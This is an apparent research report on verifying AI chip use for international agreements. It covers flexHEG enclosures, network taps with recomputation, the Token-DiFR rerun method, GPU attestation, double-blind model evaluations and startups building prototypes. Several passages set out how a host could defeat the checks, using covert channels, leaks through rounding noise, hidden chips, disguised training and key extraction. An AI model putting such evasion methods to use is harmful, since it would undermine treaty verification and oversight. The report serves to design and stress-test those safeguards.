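The largest relevant offer from the second half of 2026 appears to be public money, so it belongs with government budgets rather than philanthropic grants. In July, fundsforNGOs' *CFPs* (2026) advertised a US call for proposals, worth $1 million to $50 million, for a system to verify the origin and compliance of AI chips and other infrastructure. The call's purpose is to secure supply chains.

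AI companies have a growing interest in verification. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported in December that Dario Amodei would support a pause in frontier AI development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. That position does not commit Anthropic to paying for the equipment. Its earlier commitment to build a prototype that proves which model is running is more concrete, but if the company does the work itself, the cost will not appear in any list of grants.

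OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have all contributed to the Alignment Project, a shared research fund, so a similar fund for verification hardware would have a precedent. The OpenAI Foundation has far more to spend. IFP reports that it has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience", which could include verification, though IFP mentions no sum for verification itself. A thousandth of that commitment would be $25 million, well above the highest estimate of what philanthropists have given to verification hardware so far.

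## What to prototype: hardware inside the chip or equipment around it

The grants to named hardware projects, about $5 million in total, will not pay for every design, and developers disagree about where the equipment should go. FlexHEG seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a small processor that monitors it. Cankaya's retrofit does not modify the chips. It records the traffic in and out of a group of servers and reruns a random sample of the work. The arguments for each design come mostly from its own designers, James Petrie and Onni Aarne for flexHEG and Cankaya for the retrofit.

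### FlexHEG: a processor on the chip's data path

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the technical volume of a report for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, call the added processor the guarantee processor. In their most robust design, it controls an interlock, the only route by which data and instructions can reach the chip. A job would go through these steps:

1. The host's software declares each operation, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers or sending a block to another chip.
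2. The guarantee processor recalculates a random part of the results and compares it with the chip's output.
3. The interlock encrypts all data leaving the enclosure and gives the keys only to approved chips, which establishes which chips are working together.
4. The guarantee processor assembles the declarations into a record of the whole job and tests that record against the rules.
5. If the job complies, the guarantee processor signs a certificate, which the host can show to the verifier without revealing the job itself. If the job breaks a rule, the processor can stop the chip.

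The guarantee processor can be much slower than the AI chip because it only makes spot checks. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to repeat the work of one of the chip's 192 main processing units. Encryption needs more computing power. They estimate that encrypting everything Nvidia's older H100 sends over its fast links to other chips would take the equivalent of 3% of the H100's computing power, and encrypting its memory traffic another 11%.

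To enforce a cap on the size of training runs, for example, each interlock keeps a list of every chip whose output could have influenced its data, with the number of calculations each has done. It sends the list along with any data, and the receiving interlock merges it into its own. Listing the chips separately prevents double counting when data travel back and forth. For a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes. A host might still export a half-trained model and bring it back as fresh data with a count of zero. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require either an auditor's approval for outside data or a long delay before the chips accept them. With a three-month delay, a host that strung together ten runs to get round the cap would wait more than two years in total.

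The host keeps the chips in its own building, so these checks are only as reliable as the enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify compliance, because a host that wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid leaving visible damage. To stop a host from using its chips after it openly quits, the enclosure has to disable the chip when someone breaks in. In one possible design, a fine conducting mesh runs through the walls, and breaking the mesh makes capacitors discharge into the chip, destroying it.

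Engineers would also have to remove up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip through those walls. Repairs are another problem. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,000 chips, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and that hardware faults caused most of the unplanned interruptions. They suggest sealing spare chips inside each enclosure so that nobody has to open it after every failure.

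The rules will need updating, and no government should be able to change them alone. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the parties had signed it, say four governments out of six. A host could refuse to install an update, so each chip would also need a periodic licence that specifies the oldest acceptable version. With three-month licences, a host could keep the old rules for up to three months. Licences also give whoever issues them the power to switch off another country's chips. A permanent set of minimum rules could limit that power, but nobody could repair a security flaw in those rules without the host's cooperation.

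In the most secure version, the guarantee processor would be built into the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to the leading designs would take one to four years, and that it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stopped mattering for frontier AI. If a manufacturer began in December 2026, the changeover would therefore finish between mid-2030 and late 2034, which is later than Petrie and Aarne's target of deployment at scale by 2027.

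Adding flexHEG to existing servers would be quicker. Petrie and Aarne's preferred candidate is the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre, because it lies on the data path and operators can replace it. Amazon already installs its own cards. However, these cards do not carry the fast traffic between chips in the same rack, and they would have to read the chips' memory through connections that a skilled host might tamper with. An early flexHEG prototype is a simpler add-on that measures power from outside. New firmware for existing components would need the manufacturer's signature, and a software-only version would depend on attestation by commercial chips.

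Petrie and Aarne expect a serious attempt by outsiders to cost between $10 million and $100 million. Their estimates for the enclosure, the processor, the job records and the automatic rule checks add up to 52 to 92 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. If IFP is right that about 50 people work on AI verification, that is one to two years' work for the entire field.

### Taps and recomputation: a record of everything that crosses the boundary

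*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes the recording equipment for the retrofit, and Cankaya's overview explains what the verifier does with the records. The AI servers are inside a guarded perimeter, and every data cable to the outside runs through a gateway.

When a customer's request arrives, the host decrypts it and sends it through the gateway. To prevent secret messages from being hidden in the traffic, the gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that the gaps between them carry no information. It then hashes the contents. The gateway does the same to the model's answer on its way out.

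Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive splitter, made by fusing glass fibres together, gives the host a copy of everything the gateway sends to the verifier. The host can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else left the building. To generate the random values that go into the headers, each side's device commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them, so neither side can choose the result.

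The host keeps the original data and a list of which hashes belong to which jobs. If it altered the data, they would no longer match the hashes. Months later, the verifier can still pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The host takes those data into an isolated facility in its own data centre. The facility contains separate sets of machines trusted by the host, the verifier and a third party. Each set confirms that the data match the hashes, reruns the job and checks it against the rules.

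Rerunning a large model takes fast AI servers that are too complex for anyone to trust fully. Cankaya would give such a server the inputs but not the host's claimed output, so that a compromised server could not simply repeat the expected answer. A small, simple device would then compare the two outputs. The facility would release a verdict only if all the machines agreed. A host that could not produce the data would fail immediately, while a mismatch or a disagreement between machines would lead to an investigation.

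The gateway's designers had not yet built it when they published the design. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, about 1/2,500 the capacity of a typical 100-gigabit link. However, researchers at Rice University have cleaned headers at full speed with a reprogrammed network switch. The gateway's designers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the salaries.

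It is easier to put a perimeter around inference than around training, because a few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves and the important traffic across the boundary is text. Training uses many more chips, which exchange far larger volumes of data. The verifier would have to enclose the whole cluster or sample the light in the fast links between chips, and Cankaya lists sampling the light as an open research question.

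### Why the same input can give a different output

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip model, the software version and how many requests the server is handling together.

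The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two closely ranked tokens (words or parts of words) a language model picks. Because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it, the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same request produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its top-ranked token.

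Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far the host's text departs from the verifier's rerun and allows for harmless noise. Models usually choose tokens with some randomness. The software gives each possible token a score

s = ℓ + T × g

and picks the highest. Here ℓ is the model's own rating of the token, g is a random number, and T, the temperature, sets how much the randomness counts. The host and the verifier use the same random seed, so g is the same for both.

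The verifier feeds the host's finished text through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than generating it again, and computes the scores at every position. The gap at each position is the top score minus the score of the host's token, so it is zero when the host's token has the top score. Rounding causes occasional small gaps, but gaps are larger and more frequent if the host used a different model. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold based on honest runs.

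Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens for each set-up. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between host and verifier. When they replaced the model with a copy whose weights were compressed to 4 bits, the method could tell the two apart almost perfectly within 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A subtler change, compressing the model's working memory of the conversation to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the largest model ran on a mixture of chip types, the method could not reliably detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, but it could when host and verifier used the same hardware.

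A variant called Activation-DiFR compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, and needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit copy. The host has to save the fingerprints while it runs the model. The fingerprints also cannot prove that the model chose the text, because a host could write any text and compute valid fingerprints for it afterwards.

These tests mostly imitate a company that makes mistakes or cuts corners, but a state could hide data in the small differences that the method tolerates. Drawing on work by Roy Rinberg and colleagues, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. A data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every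 chip is fully busy and the host controls all the outputs, but the leak is by far the largest left in the gateway design.

Exact reruns would close that gap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that nearly all the apparent randomness in AI inference disappeared if the host logged five things: the model of chip, the exact weights, how the chips divided the work, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. An emulator running on ordinary processors then reproduced the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip, with no differences in the main parts of a 4-billion-parameter model. Checking 3,200 typical requests a day to a much larger model would probably take 30 or more server processors.

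Exact reruns can also expose a hidden request, because adding one to a batch usually changes the rounding in the other requests' results. But in some tests with inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size did not affect the output, so the output would not have revealed a hidden request. The experiments did not cover training, where some software adds numbers in an order that changes unpredictably from run to run.

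### How many records to check

If a host has falsified 1% of its records and the verifier checks 500 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of records that are false and n is the number of checks. It doesn't depend on the total number of records, so for the same false share, a huge data centre needs no more checks than a small one.

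Smaller violations need more checks. If only 0.1% of records are false, a verifier has a 39% chance of finding one with 500 checks and needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. The 200,000-chip fleet in Cankaya's example handles about 17 billion requests a day, so even 0.1% is 17 million requests. A covert influence campaign might need only 5,000. The chance of finding one of those with 500 checks would be about 1 in 7,000, and a 95% chance would take around 10 million checks. Sampling is therefore much better for enforcing limits on large-scale activity than for enforcing bans on rare uses, and Cankaya considers rare uses the hardest violations to detect.

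Like the earlier calculation for rechecked jobs, this result depends most on the log being complete. The verifier must also make a random choice that the host cannot predict, after the host has committed to the records.

If a check exposes a false record only half the time, the 99.3% falls to about 92%. Accurate records also have to pass. If faults make one accurate record in 10,000 fail, a verifier that checks 500 records a day will get a false alarm about every three weeks.

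### Power sensors, memory challenges and proofs of erasure

Rerunning a declared job shows that the host described it correctly, but the chips may also have had time for other work. Power sensors can help find that spare time. Petrie and Aarne consider power readings hard to fake without altering the hardware, and would use them to cross-check other evidence. Kimpson's coil, described earlier, is a working example for a single chip.

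Cankaya also wants the verifier to guard the perimeter with radio and sound detectors that transmit only an alarm, along with jammers and filters on the power lines. These measures are meant to keep any hidden channel below a few kilobits per second, because blocking such channels completely is probably impossible.

A memory challenge is a timed test of what a machine is storing. The verifier fills a server's memory with random data that the host cannot compress, then asks for pieces chosen at random. If the server still holds all the data, it reads each piece from its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds. If the host has used some of that memory for a hidden model, the server must fetch the missing pieces from another server, which takes 1 to 2 microseconds, or from a very fast solid-state drive, which takes about 3. The testing device must be close to the server to measure such small differences.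 Cankaya knew of no demonstration that could tell one server's memory from another's over a data-centre network.

The same test can also prove that memory was erased, because filling it overwrites whatever was there before. Wiping a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for drives. Regular wipes would force a host to send out the results of secret work or lose them, although drives contain some spare capacity that a wipe may not reach. The engineering company Amodo has run a first wiping test. Cankaya treats memory challenges as an optional addition to taps and would replace the isolated checking facility with zero-knowledge proofs if they became efficient enough.

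### Choosing between the designs

| | FlexHEG built into new chips | FlexHEG added to existing servers | Taps and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chipmaker | High, since it makes the monitor too | Lower, but both sides must trust the added processor and enclosure | Little, since each side uses its own checking equipment |
| Help from vendors | Essential | Needed for most versions, though less for power sensors | None from the chipmaker, but the host must reroute cables and log its settings |
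| Works on existing chips | No | Yes, in principle | Yes |
| Cheating that remains possible | Planted design flaws and broken enclosures | The same, plus false memory readings and unseen traffic within a rack | Hidden channels, data concealed in outputs, and secret work with very short results |

FlexHEG's main advantage is that it checks the computation itself. A tap can catch secret work only when the results leave, and the gateway does not stop a host from hiding instructions in incoming requests. The host could therefore run forbidden work on its monitored chips and would then need to get only a short answer out. Even faked hardware failures could carry about 1,000 bits a day, or some 125 characters of text, which is far too little to export a model but could be enough to answer a military question. FlexHEG could refuse to run the job, and with an enclosure that disables the chip, it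 could keep enforcing the rules after the host expelled the inspectors.

Cankaya's best argument for the retrofit draws on nuclear arms control, where researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust. By Cankaya's account, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A guarantee processor would be far more complex, and nobody can patch a flaw in silicon after the chip is in use. Petrie and Aarne themselves think that a state could probably break into the best current enclosures, and that a state involved in designing flexHEG could plant a weakness. In the retrofit, a fault in one side's equipment should show up as a disagreement with the other side's.

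Petrie and Aarne's partial answers are to publish the design, inspect finished chips at random and, if necessary, have three guarantee processors from different manufacturers vote on each decision. These changes would make flexHEG more like the retrofit, and a flexHEG network card would already do much of what a tap does.

For a programme with a few million dollars, the retrofit is the better first prototype. A bench version needs one AI server, one gateway and one verification server. It could show within months whether the gateway keeps up with a real link and whether the reruns match, and no chip manufacturer would have to agree to it. Taps need protection too, so the programme could also fund the tamper-evident enclosure from the flexHEG plan, which Petrie and Aarne expect to take 2 to 10 person-years. The guarantee processor can wait until a manufacturer or a much larger funder commits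 to it.

The most useful addition would be an attempt to rerun training exactly. Both designs depend on recomputation, but the DiFR and bit-exact experiments covered only inference, and many proposed agreements would restrict training. If the reruns didn't match the original training, the case for flexHEG would be stronger, because its guarantee processor would recalculate one operation at a time, so rounding errors would accumulate less.

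## Demonstrations that use security features already in commercial chips

Nobody has yet built a complete flexHEG or retrofit, but many data-centre chips already have confidential computing and remote attestation. The vendors added these features for customers who do not want their cloud provider to see their data. Since 2024 a few organisations have used them to test AI models without the tester or the model's owner revealing confidential information to the other.

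### How a chip answers a challenge

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for its GPUs (graphics processors, the most common AI chips) with the H100. The feature does not work alone. It needs a central processor with similar protection, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the server's owner cannot read it. Nvidia has published few details of the GPU side, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together from patents and by intercepting messages between components. Attestation takes five steps:

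1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into fuses on the chip, where only one internal security processor can read it. Nvidia also issues certificates that vouch for the chip's signatures.
2. At start-up, the chip confirms that Nvidia signed the firmware and takes hashes of it, known as measurements.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, or nonce.
4. The chip puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it with a key that it derives from its built-in secrets. An old report would contain the wrong nonce, so the host cannot reuse one.
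5. The verifier traces the signature back to Nvidia's certificates, confirms that Nvidia has not revoked them, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's list of correct values.

The central processor produces a similar report on the software in the virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, explains that if nobody asked for this report, a dishonest host could run the customer's program without encryption, change the program before loading it, or run a different one.

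According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, the company continues to support verification after the chip leaves the factory by publishing the correct values, running the service that reports revoked certificates, and offering to do the comparison itself. A verifier can instead do the comparison on its own machine, and may prefer to because Nvidia collects IP addresses through its online service. Intel runs a separate service that checks the central processor's report.

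A valid reply proves that a chip with a genuine key started up with the listed firmware and was in its protected mode when it answered. It does not prove that the firmware is free of flaws. For the software above the firmware, a hash helps only if the verifier knows which program it belongs to. Ideally the verifier can read the source code, build the program from it and get the same hash, but most of Nvidia's confidential-computing code is closed. One developer who had listed every step of the process still had to ask on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

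The reply also describes the machine at only one moment. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network of machines whose owners may be dishonest. Each machine gets the key to its encrypted disk only after it passes a first check, and it must then pass another about every 72 minutes.

Attestation gives partial evidence for each of the five claims that a host might have to prove:

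| Claim | What a valid reply adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are still in the declared data centre | The chips that replied are genuine | Where they are |
| The chips did only inference | Approved inference software was running at the time | What ran before and after |
| Training stayed under the limit | Approved software kept the count | Training on chips that never reply |
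| The model serving customers passed the tests | Approved software loaded weights with the right hash | Requests that the host sends to other machines |
| Nobody used the model for a forbidden purpose | An approved filter was running | Requests that disguise their purpose |

Undeclared chips are the largest gap. A host with 10,000 declared chips and 2,000 hidden ones could answer every challenge correctly, because nobody would challenge the hidden chips. Nvidia certifies each chip's key, so it could in principle supply a list of every chip it has sold, and the verifier could then ask about any that had not replied. The host might say that those chips had broken, in which case inspectors would want to see the broken chips.

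### Testing a secret model with secret questions

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a trial with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the partners tested whether a developer and an evaluator could run an evaluation together without the developer revealing its model or the evaluator revealing its questions.

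The two organisations used an H100 and an AMD processor with SEV-SNP in Microsoft's cloud, and OpenMined's program PySyft managed the exchange. Each side first supplied a mock version of its model or questions, in the right format but with invented contents. A researcher used the mocks to write the evaluation code, which both organisations read and approved. They could check the attestation through Microsoft's and Nvidia's services. The real model and questions then went into the protected machine over encrypted connections, the researcher received the results, and the machine shut down.

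The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files and running the evaluation took 71 seconds of that.

The trial supports a weaker conclusion than Harack draws from it. Harack cites it as evidence that AI verification without revealing secrets is already possible, and thinks the approach could work at scale today. But the "secret" model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the "secret" questions were five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had anything to lose if the protection failed. The evaluator could also see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. OpenMined acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial had not reached the main goal of protecting real confidential assets.

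On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that two outside organisations had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its secret weights or showing Google their questions. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used questions from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content that was harmful in Singapore's context.

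*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up for AVERI's test, a single H100 with an Intel TDX processor in Google's cloud. Both sides may have code to hide as well as data, which makes mutual inspection harder. PySyft's developers would let each side black out part of its code, as long as the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the machine, so the other side knows, without reading the hidden part, that it cannot leak anything.

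That method did not fully work for Gemini. Replacing all of Google's proprietary functions with open ones would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code went uninspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the machine's operating system and confirm its hash, because the build requires private signing keys.

Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and checked the attestation report. AVERI therefore had little chance of seeing the weights, but it still partly had to trust Google not to read its questions. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that these arrangements required more trust in Google. They report no scores and no attempt to break the protection. The pilots are good evidence that a large company will load a commercial model into a protected machine for an outside test, but weaker evidence that the outsider's secrets would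 stay protected if the company tried to steal them.

The software took far longer to develop than the tests took to run. OpenMined had worked on PySyft since 2017, with more than 400 contributors, and it credits Coefficient Giving with several years of support. Grants to named hardware projects don't include that support, so they understate the cost of building a comparable demonstration from scratch.

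### Showing which model is running

A safety test is of little use to customers if the developer serves them a different model. The Gemini pilots attested only the machine that ran the test, so they did not address this problem. In one solution, the test could record a hash of the model's weights, and attested software on the serving machines could hash the weights it loads. If the hashes match, those machines have loaded the tested model.

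*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. An outside verifier could confirm which model, scoring rules and prompt template the agency had used. Applicants would not see the model or the rules, so they could not tailor their applications to either.

Anthropic set a goal of building a prototype of "provable inference" by 30 September 2026. Its *Previous goals* (2026) defines the term as a way of signing a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights. Anthropic was concerned that a sophisticated attacker might break in and sabotage a model by modifying it after training. It had also considered studying confidential computing for the whole model development process, but in April it chose provable inference and an isolated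 research environment instead.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported on 19 October that the prototype was working. It runs on the production systems that answer real requests and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began to sign all its internal token traffic, which has caught one rare, harmless error. The company now prefers the term "inference verification" to "provable inference", which sounded too narrow, because other methods may also give high assurance.

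Anthropic's prototype runs on real traffic, while OpenMined's trials each ran a single prepared evaluation. But Anthropic is both host and verifier, and its update describes no special hardware, error rate or outside check. A company that keeps its own signing key can catch an intruder who lacks the key, but it could also use the key to sign the output of an undeclared model. For a treaty, an outside party would have to control the signing or rerun a sample of the outputs, as Token-DiFR does. Anthropic could test rerunning fairly soon by letting an outside organisation choose the sample and run the comparison.

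### What the chip vendors supply

Operators will leave confidential computing switched off if it slows their machines too much. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown by running each job with and without the protection on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips and an Intel processor with TDX. The protection slowed inference by about 1% to 3% when the software was well configured and by 30% to 40% when it was badly configured. It slowed training by 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so an independent repeat would be useful.

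Nearly all of the slowdown comes from communication, because the chips calculate about as fast as before. The central processor has to send each instruction to the GPU through an encrypted channel, which takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a small simulated model with 181 instructions per step, this made each step 2.4 times as long. Recording the instructions in advance, so that the GPU could run them all from one command, reduced the slowdown to 4%. Training is harder to speed up, because the GPUs constantly exchange data over encrypted links.

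These results make part of what Ansari wrote in April out of date. Confidential computing on GPUs seemed limited to one chip at a time then, but it now works for eight chips in one server. Those eight have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, too little for a model whose weights fill several terabytes. A large training run needs many servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of protecting traffic between servers.

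Nvidia has also developed optional location software for its customers. It uses the chip's confidential-computing features and measures how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the request must have come from within about 1,000 kilometres. A host can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but it cannot make the signal travel faster. Ansari cites an estimate that a location system of this type, with several dozen servers at known places, would cost less than $1 million over several years.

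Location checks rely on the key staying inside the chip. A host that extracted the key could put it in an ordinary computer in the declared city and use the chip elsewhere. Because installation is optional, the software is more useful to an honest owner who wants to prove compliance than to an investigator looking for smuggled chips.

Two open-source projects aim to make roots of trust easier to inspect. Google and several partners launched OpenTitan in 2019 as a design for a separate security chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra in 2022 as a block that manufacturers can build into larger chips, including GPUs. Petrie and colleagues recommended either design for flexHEG's guarantee processor. Developers can load both designs onto reprogrammable chips and experiment without paying a factory to make new ones.

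Experts from both sides of a treaty could check an open design for flaws before production. They would still have to confirm that the factory followed the design, and someone would still have to install the keys. An AI chip that includes Caliptra could also have closed firmware and circuits everywhere else.

### Friendly partners and rival states

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, users of confidential computing have to trust the vendor's design, manufacturing and handling of keys. Current products are poorly suited to large-scale training. They also give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, so they would need enclosures that prevent or record tampering. The organisers thought that a verifier checking a state's compliance could not rely mainly on reports generated inside that state's data centres, and would also need outside measurements such as power readings.

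The demonstrations provide little evidence about physical attacks, because no participant had a reason to try one. Nvidia's protection does not cover attacks in which someone opens the chip's package and probes the wiring. Gu and colleagues consider such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That reassures a cloud customer, but a state with thousands of chips could sacrifice hundreds of them to learn how to extract a key.

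Trust in the vendor would be an even larger problem, since attestation fails if the host and the chip maker collude. AVERI could reasonably trust Google, Intel and Nvidia not to collude, but a Chinese verifier checking an American data centre probably could not, because all three companies are American and the US government might be able to compel them to help. An American verifier would have the same doubt about Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre.

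If the Chinese data centre used Nvidia chips instead, the American verifier could trust the keys more. But the host would still have the chips and could attack them, and Chinese officials might fear that American firmware was leaking their secrets.

Ansari thinks attestation of AI workloads still needs research before it is fit for governance. That seems right for a treaty between rivals. Confidential computing could still be useful alongside other evidence, because a host would have to defeat it as well as the taps and sensors.

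The procedures from these demonstrations are more likely to carry over to a treaty than the security guarantees are. Rival governments would also have to prepare mock data, inspect each other's code, and agree on who receives the results. They could follow similar steps on machines that both sides guard, without relying on a vendor's keys. Citing the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues conclude that legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing costs. Rival governments would probably take much longer over both and would have good reason to refuse the uninspected code that AVERI accepted.

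A funder could learn more from another trial between friendly organisations if one of them agreed to cheat. That organisation might swap the model after the test, pass the verifier's challenge to a different machine, or hide data-leaking code in the parts it redacted. PySyft and one rented server would be enough for a first attempt, so most of the cost would be staff time.

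## Getting prototypes built: startups and engineering firms

Trials like OpenMined's can run on rented servers, but a handful of small companies do most of the work of building the taps, enclosures and power sensors. These companies publish little, so outsiders have to judge them mainly by papers, recruitment posts and their funders' records.

### Amodo Design

In the summer of 2026, the hardware engineering firm Amodo described its main project, a pilot recomputation system, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The system combines network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with DiFR, the method described earlier for comparing reruns despite rounding noise. Amodo is also working separately on packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wiping. Amodo wrote that it was still "creating" the pilot system, and the post gives no results or completion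 date. To count as a pilot in the sense used here, the rack will have to handle real workloads while the taps run.

The power work is further along, thanks to outside researchers. Amodo runs the Side Channel Cloud, which gives security researchers access to AI chips with measuring instruments attached. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used one of its H200s, with a current probe clamped around the chip's power cables, to make 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. The paper's classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power while the chip updated the model's weights.

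They then made 680 recordings of disguised training. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. The disguise that was hardest to detect hid small updates to a few extra weights among long stretches of ordinary inference. A classifier that had not been trained on this disguise detected it 48% to 88% of the time. After Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the power dip, the rate rose to at least 98%.

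Kimpson, whose coil results appeared earlier, also used an H200 at Amodo and tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. One version mislabelled every sample of prefill (when a model reads a customer's prompt) as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed every sample of the best-hidden training. The two studies sampled the current differently and ran different models, which probably explains some of the failure. Still, the 97% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's set-up did not carry over to another with the same type of chip.

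The power sensor is therefore a component prototype that has produced good measurements, but only on one chip at a time. It may be more useful as part of Amodo's pilot than alone. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given power record allows. Kimpson reports that this limit drops sharply once the verifier can rerun the declared work.

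Amodo also publishes a status report on the field. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the report shows significant progress on recomputation algorithms. The report grades three areas as "not on track": the security of the recomputation servers, proof that installers have fitted the taps properly, and physical security.

### Lucid Computing

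Lucid, a startup, is developing location verification and power telemetry. Its traffic-shaping scheme, described earlier, exists only on paper. According to MATS's *Lucid Computing*, a recruitment page for research fellows, Lucid offers customers evidence of where their data are, which model ran and whether it ran as promised. Lucid also contributes to Sovereignty Certificates, an open industry standard that uses physical limits on a chip's possible location to prove which jurisdiction the chip is in.

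Neither that page nor Lucid Computing's own plan reports how accurately Lucid can locate a chip. Lucid aims for at most 10% error when it estimates an H100's computation from its power draw, but has not given a measured error. Amodo's post describes Lucid as "currently operating" an adversarial testbed, while Lucid's plan describes a project that is just starting. The plan's goals for the end of the 18 months include prototypes of a server control module and a network card. Until Lucid publishes measurements, a funder should treat its location and power tools as components in development.

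*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a competing way to identify and locate a chip without special hardware or a vendor's key. It also cites earlier evidence that a dishonest operator can evade location checks based on network delay, so an accuracy figure from a cooperative data centre would not show that Lucid's method works against a dishonest operator.

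### TamperSec, Earendil, Saturn Data and Ulyssean

TamperSec develops enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post, Jonathan H wrote that the product "prevents nanometer modifications at AI chips", which would stop attackers from stealing model weights or disabling governance functions on the chip. The company was hiring people to design and prototype hardware, so at least part of the product was probably unfinished. To support a claim that it has a component prototype, TamperSec would need to report how often the enclosure detects intrusions and how often it raises false alarms, and the post includes neither figure.

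The Survival and Flourishing Fund names two projects for Earendil, security layers and standards infrastructure, but does not describe what either would produce. The grant listings are therefore not enough to place the projects at any of the five stages.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list confirms Saturn Data's flexHEG grant but does not record what the company built.

The same list includes flexHEG grants to Jacob Lagerros and to Lightcone Infrastructure, which he co-founded. In 2025 Lagerros founded the company Ulyssean. Entrepreneurs First, which backs new startups, describes Ulyssean's business as software and hardware for "mission-critical operations in AI data centers". In a job advert on Crowd Supply's *Teardown 2025 Sponsorship*, Ulyssean described its work as data-centre security, from opening up AI chips to proving its own designs correct. It also named individual investors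 from Anthropic, Meta and DeepMind among its backers. The flexHEG grants went through a non-profit, the Center for Applied Rationality, so they were not investments in Ulyssean. It is unclear whether the company inherited any of the prototyping work, and Lagerros would be the person to ask.

### The 2024 forecast

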